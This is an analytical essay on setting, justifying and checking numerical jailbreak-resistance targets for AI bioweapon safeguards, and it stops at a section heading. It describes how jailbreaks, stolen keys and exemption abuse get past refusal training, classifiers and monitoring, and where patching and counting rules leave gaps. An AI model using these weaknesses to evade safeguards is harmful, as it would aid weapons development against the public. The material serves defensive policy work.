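# Numerical jailbreak-resistance targets for AI bioweapon safeguards: setting them, justifying them and checking them

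## What bioweapon safeguards are meant to stop, and what they consist of

Large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT can answer advanced questions in biology, and some answers that help a vaccine researcher would also help someone trying to make a weapon. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, therefore add safeguards that block a narrow range of biological and chemical requests. Some users try to get around these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A numerical jailbreak-resistance target would be a developer's promise to keep successful jailbreaks below a stated rate, such as one a month. That figure is an illustration, and no developer appears to have adopted it.

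The newest models from two of the largest developers run behind such safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's description of the model's tests and protections, says the company treats Astra, released in September 2026, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. A model at that level could give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat. Anthropic has a similar threshold called CB-1, the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) applies it to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both released in September 2026, and to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Neither company claims to have shown that a novice could build a weapon with one of these models. OpenAI calls its label precautionary and notes that further laboratory studies may change it, and Anthropic calls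 its classification conservative.

### The attacker that developers plan for

Anthropic first switched on its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the attacker as an individual or group with basic training in science or engineering who wants to obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an undergraduate degree as an example of this training. The first filters, however, covered only biological weapons.

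Anthropic based its view of such a project on consultations with the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These experts described work that demands a lot of knowledge and skill, fails often and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. An untrained person would need more than one good answer, because they would have to ask, try something, fail and come back with another question. Anthropic therefore expects the attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months.

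OpenAI's main scenario at the High level is similar, with a novice who pursues a known pathogen and keeps probing the model for help. OpenAI suspects that such a person would struggle most with laboratory skill, especially the tacit kind that experienced people rarely write down. If so, the attacker would need repeated help troubleshooting their own failures, so OpenAI worries less about one bad response getting past one layer of defence.

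The threat model also determines what the safeguards are not meant to stop. Anthropic stated in 2025 that its safeguards do not aim to stop anyone from extracting a single commonly available fact, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent, or to defend against jailbreaks that lack general reach. The company also counts only the harm that capable AI adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools they had in 2023. This addition is usually called uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from having the AI model.

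The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that a novice would need the model's help over a long period. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a good plan in a short session and then carry it out over months with no further help, and it has no confident view of how likely that is. It provisionally set such cases aside, arguing that someone with months to spend would gain far more from months of advice. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured it. If one afternoon of good answers were enough, a jailbreak could do its damage even if the company fixed it within three days. Outsiders cannot examine Anthropic's judgement closely, because both companies withhold their detailed scenarios for fear of helping an attacker, although OpenAI has shown its own to a few trusted third parties.

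### Why the universal jailbreak is the main worry

As an illustration, suppose an attacker has forty questions and needs ten hours to find a separate jailbreak for each. That takes 400 hours before any laboratory work. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, so somebody has to find it only once. Suppose that search takes 100 hours. The remaining questions may still need some adjustment, but they take much less time.

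Attackers also don't have to find a jailbreak themselves. Someone skilled and merely curious can post one online, and an attacker then needs hardly any jailbreaking skill to use it. When Anthropic wrote its policy, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. The company interpreted its standard mainly as a commitment to end that situation.

Jailbreaks often make a model's answers vaguer or less accurate, so one that works on many questions is not necessarily dangerous. Developers measure this loss by comparing the answers with those of a helpful-only model, a version of the same model without refusals. Anthropic uses the phrase "highly effective universal jailbreak" only for a method that works across questions and keeps most of the model's detail and accuracy. Both properties are matters of degree, so someone has to set a threshold before counting such jailbreaks.

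Anthropic lists seven routes by which an attacker might get lasting help, and considers a publicly known universal jailbreak the likeliest. The attacker might instead find a private one or buy one. The other four routes involve no jailbreak in the usual sense:

- abusing an exemption that the company granted to a trusted customer;
- stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and running a private copy without safeguards;
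- using a copy that some other thief has made available;
- asking harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to something useful.

Anthropic thinks each of these four is unlikely, but a developer could keep a promise of fewer than one jailbreak a month and still be exposed to all of them.

### The layers, and what gets past each

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI also trains Astra on adversarial prompts, so that it still refuses when someone tries to persuade it to answer. OpenAI keeps this training separate from the training of its filters, which makes the two less likely to fail on the same prompt. Refusal training stops people who simply ask. Anthropic noted that in 2025 public universal jailbreaks could bypass the refusals of most models, so refusal training alone did little to stop anyone willing to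 search the internet for one.

The second layer therefore consists of classifier guards, separate models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block dangerous content. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, permissible but close to the threat model, and clearly permissible. It generates synthetic prompts and answers for each category and trains the classifiers on them. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation touches on a sensitive topic. If it does, a slower model that can reason about the content decides whether it belongs to a forbidden category. For higher-risk uses, additional classifiers monitor the activity inside the network while Astra generates an answer. If the pattern looks bad, the system pauses the reply until a separate check clears or blocks it.

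To defeat this setup, a jailbreak has to get past both the model and its guards, which is much harder than getting past the model alone. But guards cover only the topics their makers chose, and Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against routes to a weapon that it didn't plan for. Guards can also break down. Anthropic treats any period when its output classifiers fail and harmful answers get through as somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak is circulating, but worse.

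Guards also produce false positives, which are legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Whenever developers block a wider range of requests, honest biologists lose some legitimate uses, and developers choose differently from model to model. Anthropic restricts some biology research that has both good and harmful uses on Claude Opus 5.5, but not on Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, which it judges well below Opus 5.5 in the skills needed to develop new weapons.

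A real-time guard has to be fast and use little compute. Offline monitoring does not have these limits, so developers run more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards. These classifiers can find jailbreaks that the guards missed and give the developer a rough idea of how often that happens. However, they run too late to stop a user from reading an answer, and Anthropic can run them only on records that its retention and privacy rules allow it to examine. OpenAI ties its monitoring to accounts. A user who crosses certain risk thresholds may face a deeper automated review, sometimes a human review, and then a stricter setting or a ban.

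Some scientists need the help that the safeguards block. Developers make exemptions for them after checking that their organisation is genuine, keeps its systems secure and has followed the usage rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users, including biologists admitted through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Biology Research, keeps monitoring in place and still blocks the highest-risk help.

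An exemption is a deliberate gap in the safeguards. A malicious applicant might pass the vetting, or someone might steal an access key from a legitimate exempt customer. Anthropic therefore keeps monitoring exempt customers, watches for leaked keys and reserves the right to restore the safeguards.

The remaining layers find and fix jailbreaks. A red team is a group of people or systems that a developer uses to try to break the safeguards, so that it learns of weaknesses before attackers do. For Astra, OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations as well as automated attackers. It showed the human testers more than a customer sees, including which stage of the defences had blocked them. Red teams can still miss weaknesses because they work for a limited period and may not think of every attack.

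A bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reported jailbreaks, encourages people to keep looking for them after release. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its real-time guards, with more for methods that had wider reach and produced better answers. Anthropic estimated that if a skilled person needs about fifty hours to find a good one, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. That may well attract someone who would otherwise have sold the method or posted it for fun. It won't attract someone who wants to use the jailbreak or who has a better offer. Anthropic committed to checking whether jailbreaks were selling elsewhere for more than it paid.

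Anthropic hires threat intelligence firms to find jailbreaks that nobody reports. The firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreak methods on offer and stolen access keys. This search will not find a jailbreak that its finder uses alone and never mentions, which offline monitoring is most likely to catch.

Once a developer knows of a jailbreak, it can patch its safeguards. One method is to have a language model write many variations on the reported attack and retrain the classifiers on them. Anthropic says that building the new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, but deploying it can take days, and that a fix of this kind usually takes one to ten days. Patching works best against attacks that resemble the reported one. A flaw that requires a new kind of defence can take weeks or months to fix, and anyone who has the jailbreak can use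 it until then.

### A standard that no measurement can fail

Anthropic's 2025 policy required measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous capabilities. No test result could show that the measures fell short, because the policy didn't specify how much persistence they must withstand or what failure rate would be too high. Anthropic acknowledged several reasonable readings of the requirement and chose a largely qualitative one, under which it had to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It declined to set a precise target because it saw no solid way to quantify the underlying risk. Yet the same policy also required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show the system "operating within the accepted risk range", which is hard to do without saying where that range ends. OpenAI's requirement for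 Astra, that an attacker should have to spend "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak, is no more precise than Anthropic's.

Suppose a developer learned of three universal jailbreaks in one month and patched each within a week. If the standard were that safeguards must be robust to persistent attempts, a company spokesman could cite the patches to argue that the developer had met it, and a critic could cite the weeks when the jailbreaks worked to argue that it hadn't. Neither would be misreading the standard. If the developer had instead promised fewer than one universal jailbreak a month, it would have clearly broken that promise.

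To use a limit of one jailbreak a month, someone must first decide whether a jailbreak that gets answers to six of eight test questions counts. The developer must then justify setting the limit at one a month rather than ten a month or one in ten years, based on the harm a single jailbreak could do. It also needs a way to learn about jailbreaks that their finders don't report, since otherwise a month of poor monitoring would produce the same count as a safe month.

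## Deciding what counts as one successful jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the model went offline for more than two weeks. Amazon researchers had prompted the model, days after its release, into identifying software vulnerabilities. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it classed the finding as a minor jailbreak. It also noted that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

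That case concerned hacking, but the same problem would arise with a promise of fewer than one successful bioweapons jailbreak a month as soon as somebody reported a borderline one. The developer would have a strong reason to call it minor. To prevent that, the developer has to specify in the promise how borderline jailbreaks will be counted, before any are reported.

### How many questions a jailbreak must open

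Developers already pay for universal jailbreaks, so they have had to define them, and their definitions are quite different. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a technique that gets forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". The next sentence of the rules requires only that it work across "a wide range of prompts and scenarios", which is much easier to satisfy. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was stricter. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got all ten of its biological and chemical questions answered from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts.

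The research nonprofit FAR.AI set a lower bar in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), where an attack counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A jailbreak that works on six of eight questions would just miss this threshold and would fall well short of OpenAI's top prize. Anthropic's wording is unclear on whether such a jailbreak would count.

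The right threshold depends on the attacker's project. If the project has a bottleneck step, a jailbreak that gets answers to 39 of 40 questions may be worthless if the missing answer is the one for that step. A jailbreak that gets only that answer could be more useful, though it wouldn't be called universal. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* makes the related objection that more limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous. A target can partly address this problem by marking some questions as essential and counting a jailbreak as successful only if it gets answers to all of them.

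Anthropic gives accepted bounty hunters a fixed set of questions. That is sensible for a contest, but a method tuned to those questions may fail on others, so testers should check a reported jailbreak against questions its finder has never seen.

Adapting a universal jailbreak to a new question can take hours. Anthropic's 2025 public contest had eight questions on chemical weapons, and one of the four winners had a fully universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that people who already had seven answers still needed at least three hours of active work to get the eighth. At that pace, an attacker with forty questions would spend 120 hours on prompting. Someone has to decide whether a method that needs this much extra work counts as working on a new question. The simplest way is to limit the time a tester may spend on each one.

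The definition needs a limit on attempts as well as on hours, because a method that rarely works on the first try can still be quite usable unless the developer bans the account first. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a red-teaming company, measures biological safeguards by the chance of a break within one attempt. As of November 2026, that chance was 6.2 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which they probably aren't, someone who tried twenty times would have about a 72 percent chance of at least one break.

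### How much of the answer must come through

Anthropic wrote a rubric for each of the eight contest questions to measure how much detail a jailbreak loses. Each rubric listed details that often appeared when the helpful-only model answered that question, such as a temperature or a type of protocol. An answer scored points for the listed details it contained, and each question had a pass mark.

The table gives Anthropic's average scores for jailbreaks that reached the pass mark. The last column is a calculation from those scores.

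| Question | Jailbreak | Pass mark | Helpful-only model | Jailbreak as share of helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

The successful jailbreaks lost a substantial part of the detail on seven of the eight questions and scored slightly higher than the helpful-only model on the second question. Across all eight, they kept about 69 percent of the points.

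These figures probably understate what the contestants could have extracted. As Anthropic points out, people moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, so most averages are just above the pass mark. An attacker who wanted a complete answer would keep going. However, the contestants got feedback from the grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it for the sixth question.

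The pass marks varied between questions. Question 6 required 42 percent of the helpful-only score, while question 2 required 91 percent. For a later set of automated tests, Anthropic counted any answer as harmful if it contained at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer. A uniform rule like this is easier to explain and to apply to new questions, but the results depend heavily on the threshold. A jailbreak with exactly the average scores in the table would succeed on all eight questions at a threshold of 50 percent, and so count as universal, but it would succeed on only two at 75 percent.

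A rubric also counts every detail equally. Someone who gets seven of ten details may be missing three trivial ones, or the missing three may include one that the rest depend on. And because Anthropic built its rubrics from details the helpful-only model tended to repeat, a mistake the model made consistently could earn a point. Biologists would have to check the rubric before anyone relied on it for a public promise.

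### What one jailbreak was worth to novices

Rubric scores measure how much information gets through, but developers care whether that information helps. Anthropic tested this directly with a jailbreak that an expert red-teamer had developed. It recruited 24 people with a background in science or engineering but no experience in biology and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight people had only internet search, and another eight also had a helpful-only model. The last eight had a model with its safeguards on, plus a tool that applied the jailbreak for them, so they needed no jailbreaking skill. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans against a rubric written beforehand.

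The helpful-only group did significantly better than both the jailbreak group and the internet-only group. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between those two groups. It concluded that this jailbreak seriously degraded the model's abilities, but warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do.

The trial is decent evidence that the jailbreak fell well short of full access, because the gap between the jailbreak group and the helpful-only group was large enough to show up despite the small numbers. It is much weaker evidence that the jailbreak didn't help novices. With eight people in a group, a standard test will reliably detect only a difference of roughly one and a half times the normal spread of scores between individuals. If the jailbreak had raised scores by 0.8 of that spread, which researchers would usually call a large effect, a trial of this size would have found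 it only about one time in three. So the jailbreak may have helped these novices a fair amount without the trial showing it.

Participants in the jailbreak group also had trouble reaching the model and the tool at first, so Anthropic gave them three days instead of the two the other groups had. If the extra day gave them more time to think, their failure to beat the internet-only group is slightly more convincing. But they may also have lost working hours and patience to the access problems, and the jailbreak might have looked better in a trial without them. Anthropic confirmed that participants could get virology answers through the tool, which rules out the possibility that it never worked. It is unclear from the published account whether the extra day exactly made up for the trouble.

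The trial is a reason to set targets that don't count every method that gets past a classifier. Running a trial for each reported jailbreak would be too slow and expensive, though, and a developer with a monthly target needs an answer within days. Rubric scores are a cheaper substitute, but one trial can't show the score at which a novice starts to benefit. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty. The few jailbreaks that intensive red-teaming had found all seemed to degrade the model, but it was often unclear whether the loss was minor enough for them to qualify as "highly effective".

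### Who found it, who knows about it, and when two are one

Anthropic calls a jailbreak publicly known if people can readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". A method that five hundred people share in a closed chat group would not qualify, so a developer whose target covered only public jailbreaks could meet it while the group used the model freely. A target that includes private jailbreaks better reflects the danger, but it requires the developer to count jailbreaks it may never hear about.

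Who finds a jailbreak matters because the counting rule affects the developer's incentives. Suppose the developer's own red team finds a jailbreak in the released model and fixes it the same afternoon, before anyone has misused it. Counting it as a failure seems harsh, but an attacker might have found it first. Excluding such finds would let the developer classify awkward cases as its own discoveries, while including them would make it easiest to meet the target by no longer looking for jailbreaks. Counting everything is the better choice only if the developer must also keep up a stated amount of testing, so that it can't lower the number by cutting the red team's budget.

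How variants are counted can change the total more than anything else. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It reported 448 "distinct universal jailbreaks" for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals cover chemical, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats as well as biological ones. They are good evidence that the first two models were much easier to break, but Grok may have had fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, because many combinations of the same few techniques may succeed for the same reason.

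One option is to count two jailbreaks as one if a single fix stops both. But one round of retraining can stop many jailbreaks. Using about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the older half, and the success rate of the newer half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. A developer could therefore wait until it had ten unrelated jailbreaks, retrain once and report a single event.

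It is safer to count two methods as one jailbreak if they exploit the same weakness, and to have someone other than the developer decide whether they do. Anthropic's bounty pays only for "novel" jailbreaks, but Anthropic judges submissions at its sole discretion. That is normal for a prize, but with a public promise it would let the developer judge whether it had kept its own promise.

### What a cyber severity scale can offer biology

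After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. The score comes from four questions:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have (capability gain);
- how many different tasks or targets it works on (breadth);
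- how much effort and skill someone needs to turn the method into an attack (ease of weaponization);
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the method (discoverability).

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, then can use judgement to raise it but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a flaw that will take a long time to patch and a single output that is dangerous enough by itself. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, and an example of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, rates CJS-0.

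The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with its own proposal. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to the system security researchers use to rate software flaws. In *Explained*, Kumari describes it as a common method for cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't settle how to grade a biological jailbreak either.

Breadth carries over to biology most easily. Anthropic's draft notes that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broader method is more likely to cover all of them, and a weapons project involves several steps. The rule that a score can only go up also seems worth keeping, since it prevents a developer from arguing for a lower score after a bad result.

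Capability gain would need new anchors on a biological scale. The cyber draft gives its top score to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or significantly speeds up experts. Biological safeguards mostly aim to stop novices, so a jailbreak that brought a novice up to the level of a competent graduate student might score low on the cyber scale even though it is exactly what the developer fears. Experts matter too for the strongest models. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company worries about state weapons programmes as well as amateurs. A biological scale would probably need separate scores for novices and specialists, with the higher one used as the jailbreak's score.

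Ease of weaponization also means something different in biology than in hacking. A hacker can often run the model's output directly, while someone with a biological protocol still faces months of laboratory work that may fail. The useful parts of this measure are how much jailbreaking skill the user needs and whether the method keeps working through dozens of questions over several weeks.

Discoverability is useful for deciding how fast to respond to a jailbreak, because a public one reaches more potential attackers, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to count one. On the cyber scale, a confidential find scores zero for discoverability, and because the scores are added together, that zero can offset a high capability gain. For a weapon that could kill on a large scale, one malicious person with a private jailbreak may be enough to cause the harm. The scoring formula in *Quantifying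 the Unruly*, from the bounty programme 0DIN, has a similar problem. It gives 40 percent of the weight to how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, but a jailbreak's failure on other companies' models does not make one developer's users any safer.

The cyber draft also measures capability gain against the tools that exist on the day of the assessment, which would weaken a biological target if developers copied it. Anthropic illustrates this measure with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for hacking, because publishing a flaw lets defenders repair it, but biology has no equivalent of installing a patch. If a competitor released a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks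 of a well-guarded model would add little to what attackers could already get, and that model's developer could meet its target without improving its safeguards.

Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline avoids this. It will eventually become unrealistic, since some dangerous help may become available everywhere, but the baseline should change only when the developer openly revises it and explains why.

Anthropic's treatment of harmless bypasses also applies to biology. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin. When they block a biology request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers it instead. Someone who tricks Fable 5 into explaining a harmless laboratory result has bypassed the safeguards but gained nothing dangerous. According to SecurityWeek, an Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards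 and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development. This rule is reasonable as long as the developer fixes the list of harmful questions beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could redefine "meaningful" to exclude any jailbreak that somebody has just found.

### From a monthly count to time at risk

Even with a perfect definition of a successful jailbreak, "fewer than one a month" is ambiguous. Read literally, it means no jailbreaks in any month. A developer whose safeguards were jailbroken once every two months on average would still have about a 39 percent chance of breaking that promise in any given month. The promise makes more sense as an average over a longer period, such as a year.

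An average still leaves out how long each jailbreak works. The number of new ones per month is the arrival rate, and the share of time during which at least one works is the availability. Suppose that new jailbreaks arrive independently at a steady rate of r per day, and that each stays open for L days on average. The average number open at any moment is r times L. Under these assumptions the number open follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, and the chance that none is open is exp(−rL). The availability is therefore:

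1 − exp(−rL)

Suppose two developers each have one new jailbreak a month, so r is 1/30. If the first developer's jailbreaks each stay open for 3 days, rL is 0.1 and the availability is about 10 percent. If the second's each stay open unnoticed for 30 days, rL is 1 and the availability is about 63 percent. An attacker who tries on a random day is over six times as likely to find an open jailbreak in the second developer's system. A developer with four jailbreaks a month that closed each within 18 hours would also have an availability of about 10 percent, although it would miss the target badly.

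In 2025, Anthropic said it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available generally on one day in every five to ten, or less. By the formula, that would allow a new jailbreak every two to four weeks if each lasted three days, or every six weeks to three months if each lasted ten. The illustrative limit of one a month is therefore in the range Anthropic expected, at least for public jailbreaks that last only a few days. Private jailbreaks could add to the total.

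Which measure matters more depends on how long an attacker needs help. If one new jailbreak appears a month on average, the chance of at least one during a two-month project is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86 percent. An attacker who needs only one afternoon of good answers would therefore probably get it, however quickly the developer patches. If each jailbreak lasts three days, an attacker who needs help throughout the project could expect access on about six of the sixty days, and would have to find or learn a new method each time.

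A target needs a maximum jailbreak lifetime as well as an average, because the average can hide the dangerous cases. If nine jailbreaks each last a day and a tenth lasts three weeks, the average is three days, and the formula gives the same 10 percent as before. But only the tenth would let an attacker come back with follow-up questions for weeks.

The formula also assumes that jailbreaks arrive independently, but they may well come in bursts after a new release or the publication of a new technique. Jailbreaks that arrive in bursts overlap more, so the share of exposed days would be lower than the formula gives for the same count and lifetimes. For past months, a developer with dated records can instead count the days on which a known jailbreak was open, starting from its first known use rather than the day it was reported.

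### A sample target in full

The wording and numbers below are illustrative. The target limits the number of jailbreaks, the total time exposed and how long any single jailbreak stays open. Eleven jailbreaks open for three days each, without overlapping, would total 33 days, just within the 36-day limit. The target compares the model's answers with those of its own helpful-only version, so a competitor's weak safeguards can't loosen it.

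> In any twelve consecutive months, people will find fewer than twelve new successful biological jailbreaks of our released model. Jailbreaks will be open on no more than 36 days in total during those months, and no jailbreak will stay open for more than ten days. A successful jailbreak is a method that unlocks at least 30 of 40 harmful biological questions, including all five that an outside panel has marked as essential. The panel keeps the questions secret. A tester given written instructions for the method may spend one hour and twenty attempts on each question. The method unlocks a question if the tester gets an answer with at least half the rubric points that the helpful-only version of the same model scores on average. We count public and private jailbreaks, whoever finds them, including our own staff. We will not reduce our monthly hours of testing while this target is in force. Two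 methods count as one if the panel finds that they exploit the same weakness, and as two if the panel can't decide. A method that works again after we have fixed it counts as new. A jailbreak is open from the first day that we or the panel can show someone had it until the panel's testers can no longer meet the definition with it or with a simple variation. Days on which our classifiers fail and let harmful answers through also count towards the 36. This target does not cover stolen models, abused exemptions or harm pieced together from harmless-looking questions, which we report separately.

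## Deriving a target from how much added harm is tolerable

The sample target allows eleven jailbreaks a year and 36 exposed days, but nothing so far justifies those numbers over any others. One way to justify a target is to work backwards from how much extra harm the developer will tolerate from its AI. The developer estimates how many people try to build a weapon, how long they keep trying and how much the AI improves their chances. From the tolerated harm and these estimates, it can calculate how hard the safeguards must be to get past.

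Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out this method in detail in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a developer has to know what level of risk each result of a safeguard test implies in order to choose a pass mark, which is the motive for the method. The institute presents it as one of several possible approaches.

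The method covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

### The uplift model

The calculation compares two worlds, one with the safeguarded AI and one without it. The added harm per year, U, is the difference in risk between them:

U = R_post − R_none

R_post is the yearly risk with the safeguarded AI available, and R_none is the yearly risk if the developer had never released it. Both have the same form:

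R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The symbols mean the following:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year;
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt, for example in deaths;
- t is the time a person puts into an attempt, and f(t) describes how common each amount of time is;
- p_none(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds without the AI;
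- p_post(t) is the same chance with the safeguarded AI.

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, from those who soon give up to those who persist for a year. Multiplying that average by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected harm.

The published equation for R_none has a misprint. It uses the success curve for people who have the AI without safeguards instead of p_none, which the paper defines for this purpose. Anyone who used the printed version would subtract the risk of an AI without safeguards from the risk of one with safeguards. The result could never be above zero, so any safeguards would make the AI appear harmless.

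Safeguards enter through a fourth equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with the unsafeguarded AI, and r is the number of harmful requests the person gets answered. Q is the number of such requests they would work through per hour if nothing blocked them, so r/Q is the time the project would take without safeguards. E(r), the evasion cost, is the total time they spend getting past the safeguards for those r requests. Developers estimate it from red-team tests.

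The equation models safeguards only as a delay. Suppose someone needs 100 hours to work through ten requests without safeguards, and safeguards add another 50. Their chance of success after 150 hours with safeguards is then the same as after 100 hours without them. To derive a target, the developer sets U equal to the harm it will tolerate and solves for E.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Ten people a year attempt an attack. Six of them put in 100 hours each, three put in 500 and one puts in 1,500, so the average is 360 hours. Each 1,000 hours of work gives a 0.1 percent chance of success without the AI and a 1 percent chance with it. A successful attack kills 100,000 people on average.

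Without the AI, these ten people would succeed 0.0036 times a year, or about once in 280 years. With an unsafeguarded AI they would succeed 0.036 times a year, or once in 28 years. The AI therefore adds 0.0324 successes a year, or 3,240 expected deaths.

Now suppose getting past the safeguards takes each attacker 50 hours, once. Everybody loses 50 hours of useful work, and the added risk falls by about 15 percent. If it takes 500 hours, nine of the ten people have no time left to use the AI, so they work without it and keep their unaided chances. (The fourth equation, taken literally, would give them no chance, so it needs a floor at p_none.) The added risk falls by about 74 percent, and the rest comes entirely from the one person with 1,500 hours, who still gets 1,000 hours of help.

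A safeguard that attackers only have to jailbreak once is a poor defence against the most persistent attackers, who do the most damage. Patches and account bans make attackers spend time on jailbreaking again. The table compares spending that time once with spending the same amount before every 100 hours of AI-aided work. Attackers spend any leftover hours working without the AI.

| Evasion cost | Added risk removed if paid once | Added risk removed if paid before every 100 aided hours |
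|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 15% | 43% |
| 200 hours | 41% | 83% |
| 500 hours | 74% | 98% |

Requiring 50 hours of jailbreaking repeatedly protects about as well as requiring 200 hours once. The repeated requirement adds more hours the longer the project runs, so the attacker with 1,500 hours can no longer finish jailbreaking early and then work freely. A developer that measures only the time to the first jailbreak will miss this effect, which is why Clymer and colleagues add to a red-teamer's recorded time whenever the system would have banned them.

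If the developer tolerates 1,000 expected deaths a year, the one-off effort required for a jailbreak has to be at least 425 hours. If it tolerates 100, the effort has to be at least 1,250 hours. The calculation doesn't determine which of these tolerances the developer should accept. Clymer and colleagues suggest converting the qualitative risk levels in a company's safety policy into numbers, so that a capable AI with safeguards is no riskier than a less capable one without them, but somebody still has to choose those numbers.

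### From hours to jailbreaks a month

The answer so far is in hours of effort, whereas a target such as one jailbreak a month is a rate. Clymer and colleagues don't convert one into the other, but a rough conversion is possible. While a public universal jailbreak is open, anyone who knows of it can evade the safeguards with almost no effort. If attackers work at a steady pace, with unrestricted access whenever a jailbreak is open and none at other times, the added harm is the availability multiplied by the 3,240 deaths that an unsafeguarded AI would add.

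A limit of 1,000 deaths allows an availability of 31 percent, and a limit of 100 allows 3 percent. The earlier formula for availability then gives the highest rate of new jailbreaks the developer can accept.

| Average time each jailbreak stays open | Limit of 1,000 expected deaths a year | Limit of 100 expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3.7 a month | one every 3 months |
| 10 days | 1.1 a month | one every 11 months |
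| 30 days | one every 3 months | one every 2.6 years |

With these inputs, a target of "fewer than one a month" is about right for a developer that tolerates 1,000 expected deaths and takes ten days to close a jailbreak. The same method could support a target ten times higher or lower if the inputs were different. How long a jailbreak stays open (first column) affects the target as much as the chosen limit on expected deaths does.

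The weakest assumption is that an attacker seeks help at a steady pace. A patient attacker could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak works and do laboratory work in between. The safeguards would do little more than delay that person, and the tolerable rate would be much lower than the one in the table.

### When the safeguards suddenly fail

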